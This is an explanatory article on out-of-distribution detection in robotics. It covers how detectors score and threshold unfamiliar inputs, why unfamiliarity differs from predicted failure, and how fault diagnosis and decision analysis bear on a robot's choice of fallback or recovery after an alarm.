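# From detecting unfamiliar inputs to recovering safely: why out-of-distribution detection alone does not tell a robot what to do

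## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what does a detector report?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters in robotics because many robots now rely on learned components, such as neural networks that find objects in camera images, predict how people will move, or turn images directly into motion. Such a component tends to work well on in-distribution inputs, which are similar to its training data, but it can fail on OOD inputs without any outward sign. An OOD detector is a program that gives each input an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is one kind of runtime monitor, which is any check that runs while the robot works and can raise an alarm.

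An alarm does not determine what the robot should do next. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always choose an action, even when its monitor indicates that a learned component is no longer reliable. Software that sorts photographs can decline to label one, but a robot holding a hot pan cannot decline to act, because standing still is also an action with consequences. Choosing a sensible action after an alarm is a separate engineering problem, and its difficulty depends on how much information the alarm contains.

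### How a robot learns, and why acting changes the problem

To train a perception network, engineers collect images, people label them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The engineers then test the network on images held back from the same collection. A good result is evidence that the network works on images of that kind, but engineers can infer little from it about other images.

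A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. In behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated copy of it tries out actions, and training favours those that lead to a higher reward, a number engineers define to measure success. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a weakness of behaviour cloning: the demonstrations cover only the states the demonstrator passed through. A slightly misaligned grasp can take the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, so a policy can imitate its examples closely and still fail at the task.

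This happens because a robot works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the world and so affects the policy's next observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the policy as helping to generate its own future inputs. An image classifier's answer to one picture, by contrast, has no effect on the next picture it receives.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator would meet, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In a closed loop, it can reach T²ε in the worst case, because one early mistake can put the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where every remaining step goes wrong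 too. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 10. The paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner actually reaches and the learner is retrained on them. The expected number of mistakes then falls to roughly Tε, provided the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake.

The closed loop also complicates detection. A robot's inputs arrive in long, correlated runs. Sinha and colleagues note that a self-driving car will probably meet one kind of weather on a given trip, although its training images were shuffled together from many kinds. Something can also be wrong when every individual observation looks ordinary. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* delays the sensor readings by up to ten steps. Each late reading is familiar on its own, so a detector can catch the delay only by comparing the reading with the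 surrounding readings and actions.

### Shifted conditions and the limits of one model

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and use. In the standard classification of shifts, x is the input, y is the correct output, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each output is to be correct given the input.

- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night.
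- In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same: a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians, who look much as they did before.
- In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different output. A drone's motors wear out, for example, and the same command produces a different movement.

The boundaries between these kinds of shift are less clear than the formulas. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also count the arrival of an entirely new class of object as a label shift. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, which have no labelled right answers, they distinguish sensory shifts from semantic ones. A sensory shift, such as nightfall, changes only the observations, while a semantic shift, such as a loss of tyre grip, changes how the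 world responds to the robot's actions. Sinha and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of OOD data. In practice, "unlike the training data" means unlike it by whatever measure the detector's designer chose.

All of these terms compare one body of data with another, without reference to a particular model. But a robot's designer usually wants to know where a particular model can be trusted. Sinha and colleagues treat that as a separate question, which they call functional uncertainty. They observe that even without a shift, a model can do badly on a rare input that the training data barely covered.

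The review by Hodge and colleagues illustrates the difference with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but appears in only a few training images. A third sign may appear often enough in the training data, but the network still fails to recognise it because of the training settings the engineers chose. A detector that compares inputs with the training data would probably give this third sign a low unfamiliarity score, since the data contain many similar examples. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning* gives an example of the opposite mismatch, in which a robot that learned to stack cubes meets a bigger cube that looks new but that it can handle.

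### How a detector computes its score

An anomaly score is a single number that is higher when an input is less like familiar data. Most scores measure a distance, a reconstruction error or a disagreement.

The distance methods start from features, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an image partway through its calculation. Similar images tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest training example, or from the training average. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap from the average relative to the normal spread of the data:

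d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the brightness of familiar images averages 120 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with brightness 90 scores 3. If two features normally rise and fall together, an input with one high and the other low gets a large score even though each value is ordinary on its own. The method assumes that familiar data form one roughly elliptical cloud, which may not be true.

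Reconstruction error relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a much shorter description and then rebuilds the original from it. Engineers train it on familiar data only, and the score is the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. The premise is that the network will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Sometimes it rebuilds them well, as Mittag and colleagues warn, and the detector then misses them. (A nearly black image, with so little detail to rebuild, could plausibly be one of those cases.)

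To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several networks on the same task, each on a different random sample of the data. The networks should give similar outputs where training data were plentiful, but their outputs may diverge elsewhere because training did not constrain them there. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a table. Estimates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 metres have a variance of 0.004, while estimates of 0.4, 2.0, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.8 metres have a variance of 0.38. The detector reports this variance as its score, which is not a probability of error, and all five networks can give the same wrong estimate. Spread among a policy's own actions is even harder to interpret, because some policies generate actions by random sampling, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these actions can vary greatly from one moment to the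 next.

Each of these numbers is a proxy for what the designer cares about, and it can be a poor one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features landed among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

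The choice of score also matters a good deal for machines that act. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Averaged over the faults, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.649, the autoencoder 0.705 and ensemble disagreement 0.720. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and scores the prediction error, reached 0.874. The type of fault also made a large difference. The best detector for noisy sensors reached 0.999, while the best for delayed readings reached only 0.697.

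The simulated lander, with its eight sensor values, is much simpler than a robot with cameras, but a test on real hardware gave a similar result. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot plugging in cables at a data centre while a technician steered it remotely. Reconstruction error flagged 45.8% of the failed runs. A score from a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its recent observations and actions, flagged 95.1%. There were only nine failed runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with the closed-loop expectation that a detector does better with the recent history and the actions than with one image at a time.

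### From a score to an alarm

Designers must choose a threshold for the score. They rarely have examples of everything that might go wrong, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data alone, though some use recorded faults instead. To set it from familiar data, they score familiar inputs not used in training, sort the scores and pick one near the top as the threshold.

If the threshold is the 95th smallest of 100 familiar scores, about 5.9% of new familiar inputs will raise an alarm, slightly more than the expected 5%. A new familiar score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps before, between and after the old ones, and six of those gaps lie above the threshold, which gives 6/101. Conformal prediction corrects for this by setting the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of N scores, where α is the tolerated alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up, as given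 in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). For 100 scores and a tolerated rate of 5%, the threshold is the 96th score, and the alarm rate drops to 5/101, just under 5%.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no response was needed, and a missed alarm is a failure to raise one when a response was needed. The calculation above limits how often familiar inputs set off the detector. It does not limit missed alarms, because those depend on how high the inputs that need a response score, and the designer had none of those inputs to measure. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed ones.

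At a false-alarm rate of five in a hundred, a robot that processes ten images a second would average 30 alarms a minute in familiar surroundings. Because neighbouring images are nearly identical, the alarms would come in bursts. Ward and colleagues therefore smooth the score over time, take the highest value in each run and set the threshold on those maxima, so that the tolerated rate applies to whole runs rather than to single images. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, and raises an alarm only after several scores in a row exceed the threshold. This filters out brief spikes but slightly delays the alarm when the trouble is real.

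The arithmetic holds only while new runs are of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings all break that condition. They aimed for 85% of normal runs to pass without an alarm, and the actual share ranged from 65% to 88% across the scores they compared. They had seven normal runs for setting the thresholds and seven for checking them.

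### A robot that learned only in lit rooms

Suppose a household robot has wheels, one arm, a camera, wheel encoders that count the turns of its wheels, and a bumper that registers contact. Its nominal controller, which does its task in ordinary conditions, is a policy that engineers trained only in lit rooms. One evening the robot is carrying a cup from the living room to the kitchen, and the kitchen light is off.

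The robot's OOD detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from the features of each camera image. Suppose its threshold, set using images of lit rooms, is 3.1. In the living room, the scores stay around 2 and the detector reports no alarm. When the robot enters the kitchen, the score jumps to 9.4 and the detector reports an alarm. The output doesn't indicate that the kitchen is dark, and a sheet of paper over the lens might have produced the same score and alarm. It also contains no information about the cup, the floor or what the robot should do next. Hodge and colleagues require a detector only to classify an input as in or out of distribution and, ideally, to provide a score.

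The detector also scores the camera image, not the room. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports a test of four learned policies on a small robot arm, first in normal light and then in less than a tenth of that light. The recorded images were barely darker. So in a merely dim kitchen, the household robot's score might hardly change, and that could be correct, because the policy receives the same nearly normal image as the detector.

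A policy that works in weak light can still fail in full darkness. *U-DiT Policy* (2025) tested two learned policies, with five attempts each at stacking a block and closing a laptop lid. In weak light, the better policy stacked the block four times and closed the lid three times. With no light, neither policy stacked the block, and only one closed the lid, once. Dyson's robot vacuums have a similar limit. In *How does my robot navigate in the dark?* on Dyson's support forum, community manager Stuart advises owners to keep rooms adequately lit because Dyson did not design the vacuums for complete darkness.

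### Detection, fallback and recovery

Detection ends once the detector has output a number and raised an alarm. What the robot does because of the alarm is its response. In a fallback, the robot gives up the task, at least for now, to keep itself and its surroundings safe, as when the household robot puts the cup down and waits. In a recovery, the robot returns to a condition from which it can resume the task, such as a position from which the household robot can finish the delivery.

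Older work on monitoring mostly treated an alarm as a reason to fall back. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes the alarm as a trigger for handing control to a simpler but safer system or a human operator, or for switching to a fail-safe mode. The contrast with recovery is clear in the system by Zhang and colleagues, which borrows its monitoring signal from an earlier detector called SAFE. Both systems monitor the same internal layer of the robot's network, just before it issues motor commands. When SAFE raises an alarm, the robot abandons the task, whereas an alarm in the newer system starts a search for a way to return the arm and any displaced objects to a state from which the policy can continue.

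## Does unfamiliar mean dangerous?

Every response to an alarm has a drawback. A robot that abandons its task leaves the cup undelivered, and one that searches for a way back loses time and may knock something over. Responding is worthwhile only if the robot was about to fail, and an OOD detector doesn't measure that. A robot can succeed on an unfamiliar input, such as the bigger cube that one could still stack, and a network can fail on a familiar one, such as the common road sign that one misread. The household robot could succeed or fail on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

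| | The robot would succeed | The robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It carries the cup across the lit living room. The detector is rightly silent. | It reaches for an ordinary cup in good light, grips it off-centre and drops it. Even a perfect OOD detector misses this. |
| Unfamiliar input | Someone has repainted the living room, but the floor and furniture are as before. The alarm is false. | The kitchen is completely dark and the policy cannot find the counter. The alarm is useful. |

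Robots can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, and neither is rare. Christopher Agia's Stanford thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, includes a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box together. The learned policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar size or proportions. Suppose the robots made 100 runs of each kind. Even a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every unfamiliar box and no familiar ones, would miss 9 of the 68 failures and interrupt 41 of the 132 successes.

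### A repainted corridor and a traffic cone

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, using a small robot car that steers by camera and must avoid collisions. A new wall colour should not change how the car drives, but an unfamiliar kind of obstacle should make it cautious.

Their method starts with a collision predictor, a network that takes a camera image and a planned sequence of steering actions and estimates the time until a crash. They also trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a range of possible short descriptions instead of a single one. For each new image, the system draws several descriptions from that range and rebuilds an image from each. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct only the training corridors, so the rebuilt images tend to have familiar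 colours, but ideally the walls and obstacles stay where they were. The collision predictor then estimates the time until a crash for every rebuilt image. These estimates should be similar for a repainted wall, but a traffic cone may be rebuilt as a different object each time, which makes the estimates vary.

The car calls for a person when μ − βσ is below 2 seconds, where μ is the average estimate, σ is the spread and β sets how cautious the car is. With μ at 5 seconds and β at 2, a spread of half a second gives 4 seconds, and the car drives on. A spread of 2 seconds gives 1 second, and the car calls for a person.

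In simulation, the car trained in three environments and was then tested in a fourth with the same layout but new wall and floor textures. Rebuilding the images improved every collision predictor the team tried. An alarm that used only the autoencoder's measure of how unfamiliar the image was did far worse than everything else. In a second test, the full method's uncertainty stayed low in familiar scenes and rose when a cone came into view.

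The team also used recordings from a real car, training on one building and testing on another. With the threshold set so that the car drove itself half the time, the unfamiliarity score averted 23.6% of crashes. This was worse than chance, since calling for help at random half the time would have averted roughly 50%. One possible reason is that a wall fills the camera's view just before the car hits it, and a plain surface is easy to rebuild. An ensemble of collision predictors averted 89.6% of crashes without the rebuilt images and 91.4% with them. When the car drove itself 90% of the time, the unfamiliarity score averted 7.6%, the ensemble 65.2%, and the ensemble with rebuilt images 64.0%. Most of the benefit on the real car therefore came from predicting collisions, and the rebuilding step added little. All these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a call for help always prevents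 the crash.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned the distinction into a rule for testing monitors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A good monitor rejects inputs outside this set and accepts those inside it, whether or not they resemble the training data. The scope depends on the network, so retraining changes which alarms are correct.

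They argue partly from the lack of an agreed definition of OOD data. When they brightened a set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the photographs became OOD. It is much easier to tell whether the classifier got a given photograph right, because the photographs have labels.

They then asked how much a perfect OOD detector would improve safety. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and ran two networks on every pairing, which made 54 scenarios. Some unfamiliar sets contained new classes of object, others contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and the rest contained adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a network. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never got this wrong.

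Such a detector works best on images from new classes, because the network has no correct label to give them and every alarm they raise is justified. Even in tests with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. On altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

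For every 1,000 photographs, the classifier makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 at the third brightness level. In a set with 1,000 of each, the perfect OOD detector rejects the whole second group, which catches 448 of the 511 errors (88%) but also discards 552 correct answers.

The choice of test also affected which real monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws a boundary around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. It caught the largest share of model errors, but this advantage did not appear when the team scored the same monitors on spotting OOD images. They also found that a monitor fitted to all the training images learns to treat the ones the classifier gets wrong as safe. One classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors Outside-the-Box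 caught from 75% to 77%, a small gain with almost no drawback.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera, notes that many OOD detectors can serve as error detectors unchanged. Engineers only have to score them differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same name for a different test, which checks whether the network's internal features include the ones its answer is known to depend on. If they are absent, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident.

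The rule is harder to apply to a policy because, unlike a photograph with one right label, a task such as reaching for a cup can be done in many acceptable ways. A poor movement may also do no harm if the next one corrects it. It is therefore more natural to predict whether the whole attempt will fail.

### Predicting that the task will fail

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a failure predictor that learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when two scores are high at the same time.

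One of FIPER's scores measures how unfamiliar observations are. A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's features for each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to reproduce that list. The second network's error is small for observations like those in the successful runs and larger for others, so it can be used as an anomaly score. FIPER adds up the errors over a short recent window, because policies often handle one odd image but are less likely to handle a long series of them.

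The other score measures how uncertain the policy's choice of action is. FIPER monitors policies that generate actions by random sampling, so it can draw many possible action sequences for the same observation. It sorts the sampled moves into bins and computes their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of moves in each bin. Variance would be misleading because it can be higher when the policy has two clear plans than when it has none. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and of ten sampled moves, five go 10 cm left and five go 10 cm right. The variance is 100 cm², and with bins 2 cm wide, the entropy is 1 bit. If the ten moves are instead spread evenly between 9 cm left and 9 cm right, the variance falls to 33 cm², but the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

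Each score produces a different kind of false alarm. A policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and it may hesitate briefly in a familiar one because the people who demonstrated the task did it in different ways. Requiring both scores to stay high before raising an alarm filters out many of these cases. On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either score could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

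The average of FIPER's two rates is 78%, against 69% for the best competing method. The action score alone reached 74% and the observation score alone 67%, which suggests that uncertainty in the policy's actions is a better sign of failure than an unfamiliar scene. Performance varied by task, from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The main figures are somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks. A stricter type of threshold, which guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar successful runs, caught 72% of failures and let 84% of successful runs continue. Even at its best, FIPER interrupts about a third of the runs that would have succeeded.

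Sentinel, a monitor in Agia's thesis, works without measuring unfamiliarity. The policies it monitors plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. A component called STAC scores how much the two distributions of actions differ over the overlapping period. A policy that plans to go left and a moment later plans to go right gets a high score. STAC adds up these scores over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

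In the box-closing task, Agia compared STAC with three detectors that measure how similar an observation is to those in successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, all three caught every failure, but they also flagged every success. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 7% of the successes. With familiar boxes, the similarity detector that used the policy's own features caught only a quarter of the failures. The similarity detectors did much better in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, because the unfamiliar shapes there tended to cause failures. How well unfamiliarity predicts danger depends on the task, and a developer can't know that without testing.

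STAC can also miss failures in which the policy's planned actions stay consistent over time, such as when the robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught 44% of the failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing, and together they caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

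Römer and colleagues got weaker results when they tested STAC themselves. It averaged 68% across their five tasks and scored 48% on block sorting, slightly worse than guessing. They suspect that adding up scores over a whole run works largely because failed runs last longer and so reach higher totals. If they are right, STAC is partly measuring how long a run has lasted, and its alarms will tend to come late.

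The poor results reported in *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) are weak evidence against OOD detectors. The paper, which presents a system that searches for conditions in which a policy fails, tested two small image networks as failure detectors on three simulated tasks. The larger one caught 60%, 10% and 47% of failures, with false-alarm rates of 66%, 16% and 49%. The smaller one caught 39%, 7% and 8%, with false-alarm rates of 26%, 8% and 13%. The paper calls these networks OOD detectors, but both are classifiers with two outputs, success and failure. Their results show that a small network struggles to recognise a coming failure in a single image, and have little bearing on the anomaly scores discussed earlier.

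### The case for detecting unfamiliarity anyway

The practical argument for plain OOD detection starts from the difficulty of collecting failures. Making a robot fail on purpose endangers the robot and whatever is near it, and there are more ways to fail than any collection could cover. Every developer already has familiar data, so, according to this argument, difference from those data is the one warning signal available from the start. Critics of plain OOD detection accept that failures are hard to collect, and Guérin and colleagues fit their own monitors without any examples of unsafe inputs.

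The premise is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Like OOD detectors, FIPER and STAC need no data from failed runs, and they get useful information from the policy's actions. However, they require a policy that samples its actions, which not every robot has. They also guarantee no limit on missed alarms, and neither do OOD detectors. Agia acknowledges that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs.

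A stronger defence of OOD detection is that failure predictors can also become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines predictors that use the hidden states of vision-language-action models. When the scene or the wording of the instruction changes, their risk scores can shift so much that a threshold set on familiar runs gives late warnings or none. An OOD detector could therefore serve the more modest purpose of warning that conditions are outside those in which the failure predictor's threshold was reliable. *VLA-Scope* (2026) similarly separates OOD detection from failure prediction. Its classifiers detect OOD inputs and sort them into seven known kinds of disturbance, and a separate predictor uses that classification as context when estimating the risk of failure.

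That arrangement still needs a detector that can recognise unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues doubt that detectors built on ordinary classifiers can. Their test with dogs showed a problem with a classifier's features, but its confidence is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the network does not strongly favour one known label. A familiar photograph with two objects in it can cause that, while an image of an unknown kind may get one label with high confidence. Across 14 networks, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed when thresholds were set to let 95% of familiar images pass.

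A better formula would not fully solve this. The team trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not separate them completely. More training data can even weaken detectors that rely on disagreement between plausible versions of a network. As familiar examples accumulate, those versions agree more, so their disagreement becomes a poorer signal of unfamiliar inputs.

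Models that estimate how common an input is have a different problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with an example where each input is a single number. Familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual. But if both kinds of data are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times likelier to be unfamiliar than familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times likelier to be familiar. The detector would need information about the unfamiliar data to distinguish the two cases.

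Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so it is unclear how much applies to the features inside a robot's policy. Some of this insensitivity is useful for predicting failures, though it is dangerous when the network misses a difference that matters. For example, designers want a policy whose features don't change with the colour of the walls, and a detector that uses those features won't react to wall colour either. Li and colleagues found that training a network the opposite way, to be unsure about unusual images, cut its accuracy on mildly altered ones by more than ten percentage points.

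### What a failure prediction leaves out

Römer and colleagues define the prediction target as whether the policy will fail to complete the task if it keeps running until the time limit. Even a predictor that was never wrong would therefore forecast the outcome of only one course of action. In the dark kitchen, it would predict that the household robot will fail if it carries on, but it would not estimate what happens if the robot puts the cup down, backs into the lit living room or switches on the light.

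Sentinel offers slightly more because it separates erratic behaviour from lack of progress, and Agia points out that only erratic behaviour calls for an immediate reaction. This helps the robot decide how fast to respond, but it still has to choose what to do. Even stopping, the most obvious alternative to carrying on, can be wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested its failure detector by moving blocks, changing their colours and putting three on the table instead of two. The task remained possible every time, so standing still was never a valid action.

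## What does a robot need to know, beyond the alarm, to choose an action?

The same alarm can go off for a block of a new colour, when the robot should carry on, and for a dark kitchen, when it probably shouldn't. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the question of what a system should do once it detects an unfamiliar input, and described it as mostly unexplored.

Even after a correct alarm, the robot has to choose among its actions, including standing still. The best action depends on what caused the alarm, which sensors still work, what the robot can do, what each action would lead to from its current state, and how much time is left. An anomaly score measures none of these, so two situations can produce the same score but require different actions. If a designer maps scores directly to actions, the robot will take the wrong action in one of those situations.

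The household robot has just entered the dark kitchen with a cup in its gripper and a score of 9.4. The score could be the same in situations that call for different actions, so the robot also needs to know which of its sensors still work, what is around it and how long it has to decide. If only the camera has failed, it can retrace its path by counting wheel turns, but not if the wheel encoders have failed too. Backing out is harmless if the floor behind it is clear, but dangerous if a toddler has followed it in. The robot can take a minute to decide if it is standing still, but may have only a second if it is rolling towards a step.

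### The dark kitchen as a decision

Suppose the alarm has only two possible causes. Either the lights are off, with probability p, or something is covering the camera. The robot can put the cup down and reach for the light switch, whose position it remembers, or it can back out into the living room. The penalties below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | Lights off | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|
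| Reach for the switch | 1 | 20 |
| Back out | 5 | 5 |

If the lights are off, reaching for the switch turns them on and the delivery continues. If something is covering the camera, the robot gropes along a wall it cannot see, possibly next to a person, and may switch off a light that was on. If the robot backs out, the delivery fails in both cases.

The expected loss from reaching is p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 19p. This is below 5, the loss from backing out, only when p exceeds 15/19, about 0.79. On a winter evening in a tidy house, p might be 0.9, which gives an expected loss of 2.9, so the robot should reach. At noon, in a house where a child likes putting stickers on the robot, p might be 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 10.5, so the robot should back out, even though the out-of-distribution score is the same.

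Both causes produce the same score, so a more accurate detector wouldn't help the robot tell them apart. It needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get by turning its camera toward the lit living room. If the image stays black, something is covering the lens.

At p = 0.7, the robot without such a test should back out, for a loss of 5. With a perfect test that adds no loss, it would reach in the 70% of cases where the lights are off and back out in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. The test is therefore worth up to 2.8, and the robot should turn around if doing so adds a loss of less than that.

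Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one were right 90% of the time under either cause, the expected cost would be 2.93, still well below 5. A test that was right only 60% of the time would not help, because a result of "lights off" would raise p only from 0.7 to 0.78, just short of the 0.79 needed, and the robot would back out whatever the result.

### Finding out which part has failed

Engineers divide fault diagnosis into detecting that something is wrong and identifying the cause. Knowing the kind of distribution shift isn't enough to identify the cause. Hodge and colleagues list both blurred images from a faulty camera and unexpectedly heavy fog as causes of covariate shift, although the first requires a repair and the second requires different driving.

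One way to find a faulty sensor is to check it against others. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory that computer scientists developed for machines with several processors. Each unit tests some of the others. A working unit gives correct verdicts, but a faulty one may give any verdict at all. A system is t-diagnosable if the verdicts always identify every faulty unit, provided no more than t are faulty. With n units, this requires

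n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t other units must test each one, among other conditions. Two sensors that check each other therefore cannot identify even a single fault, while three can.

Having enough units isn't sufficient. If five units form a ring, each testing the next, and only the fifth unit's test of the first fails, the first may be the only faulty unit. But the second could also be faulty, if the first wrongly passed it and it happened to judge the third correctly. The test results are the same in both cases, so this ring can identify one fault but not two.

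In the kitchen, the household robot's wheel encoders register movement while its camera image stays the same. Either the camera isn't seeing anything or the wheels are slipping on a wet floor. A third sensor that measures acceleration and rotation could show that the robot is moving, which would suggest that the camera isn't seeing anything. The robot could then rely on its wheel counts when backing out. But a dark room and a covered lens would both produce this mismatch, so the cross-check doesn't tell the robot whether to reach for the light switch.

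In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone applied cross-checks to Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles reported by the camera, the radar, the lidar (a laser scanner) and the software that merges all three, checking for obstacles that were missing, misplaced or mislabelled. In their scheme, an OOD detector is one more test, and a failed result suggests that a particular network has received an unfamiliar input. A program then looks for the set of faults that best explains all the results, allowing for tests that miss faults or raise false alarms.

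The best method judged 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, against 84.9% for a simple rule that blames everything involved in a failed test. These figures make both look better than they are, presumably because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The method was right about 85% of the faults it named, but it found only 67% of those that occurred. It was also worse than the simple rule at detecting that anything was wrong (76.7% against 89.1%), because it sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. A robot may therefore need separate programs for raising the alarm and explaining it.

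The guarantees also depend on the quality of the tests. If every test failed exactly when something it checked was wrong, the results would always identify up to five simultaneous faults. The number drops to three if a test can pass when everything it compares is wrong in the same way, which can happen when two networks learned from similar data. If a test can pass despite any fault, there is no guarantee.

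The right action also depends on how much time the robot has. In one scenario from Antonante and colleagues, a deer crosses the road, and the car's radar detects it but the camera doesn't. The monitor identified the camera's error 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at 8.43 metres a second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. At that speed, the deer was about 61 metres away. A car doing 30 metres a second with the same brakes would need 75 metres to stop, so it would have to steer around the deer as well as brake, even though the diagnosis would be the same. Antonante and colleagues say their monitor does not prescribe a response, and leave that to future work.

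### Tracing a fault to its source

Diagnosis is also hard because one fault can set off many alarms. When a sensor fails, every component that uses its data may fail as well. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes driverless shuttles that carry a graph of these dependencies. If a component reports an error and something it depends on has also failed, the software filters out the dependent component's error. This leaves the component where the fault began, which is the one the system should respond to.

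Other methods give a partial explanation. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) complain that OOD detectors often give a yes or no without a reason. Their system forecasts a robot's movements and, when a forecast looks abnormal, ranks the quantities that contributed most. For one simulated ship, it listed forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. This list shows where the abnormality appears, but either strong wind or a damaged thruster could plausibly produce it, and a captain would handle the two differently.

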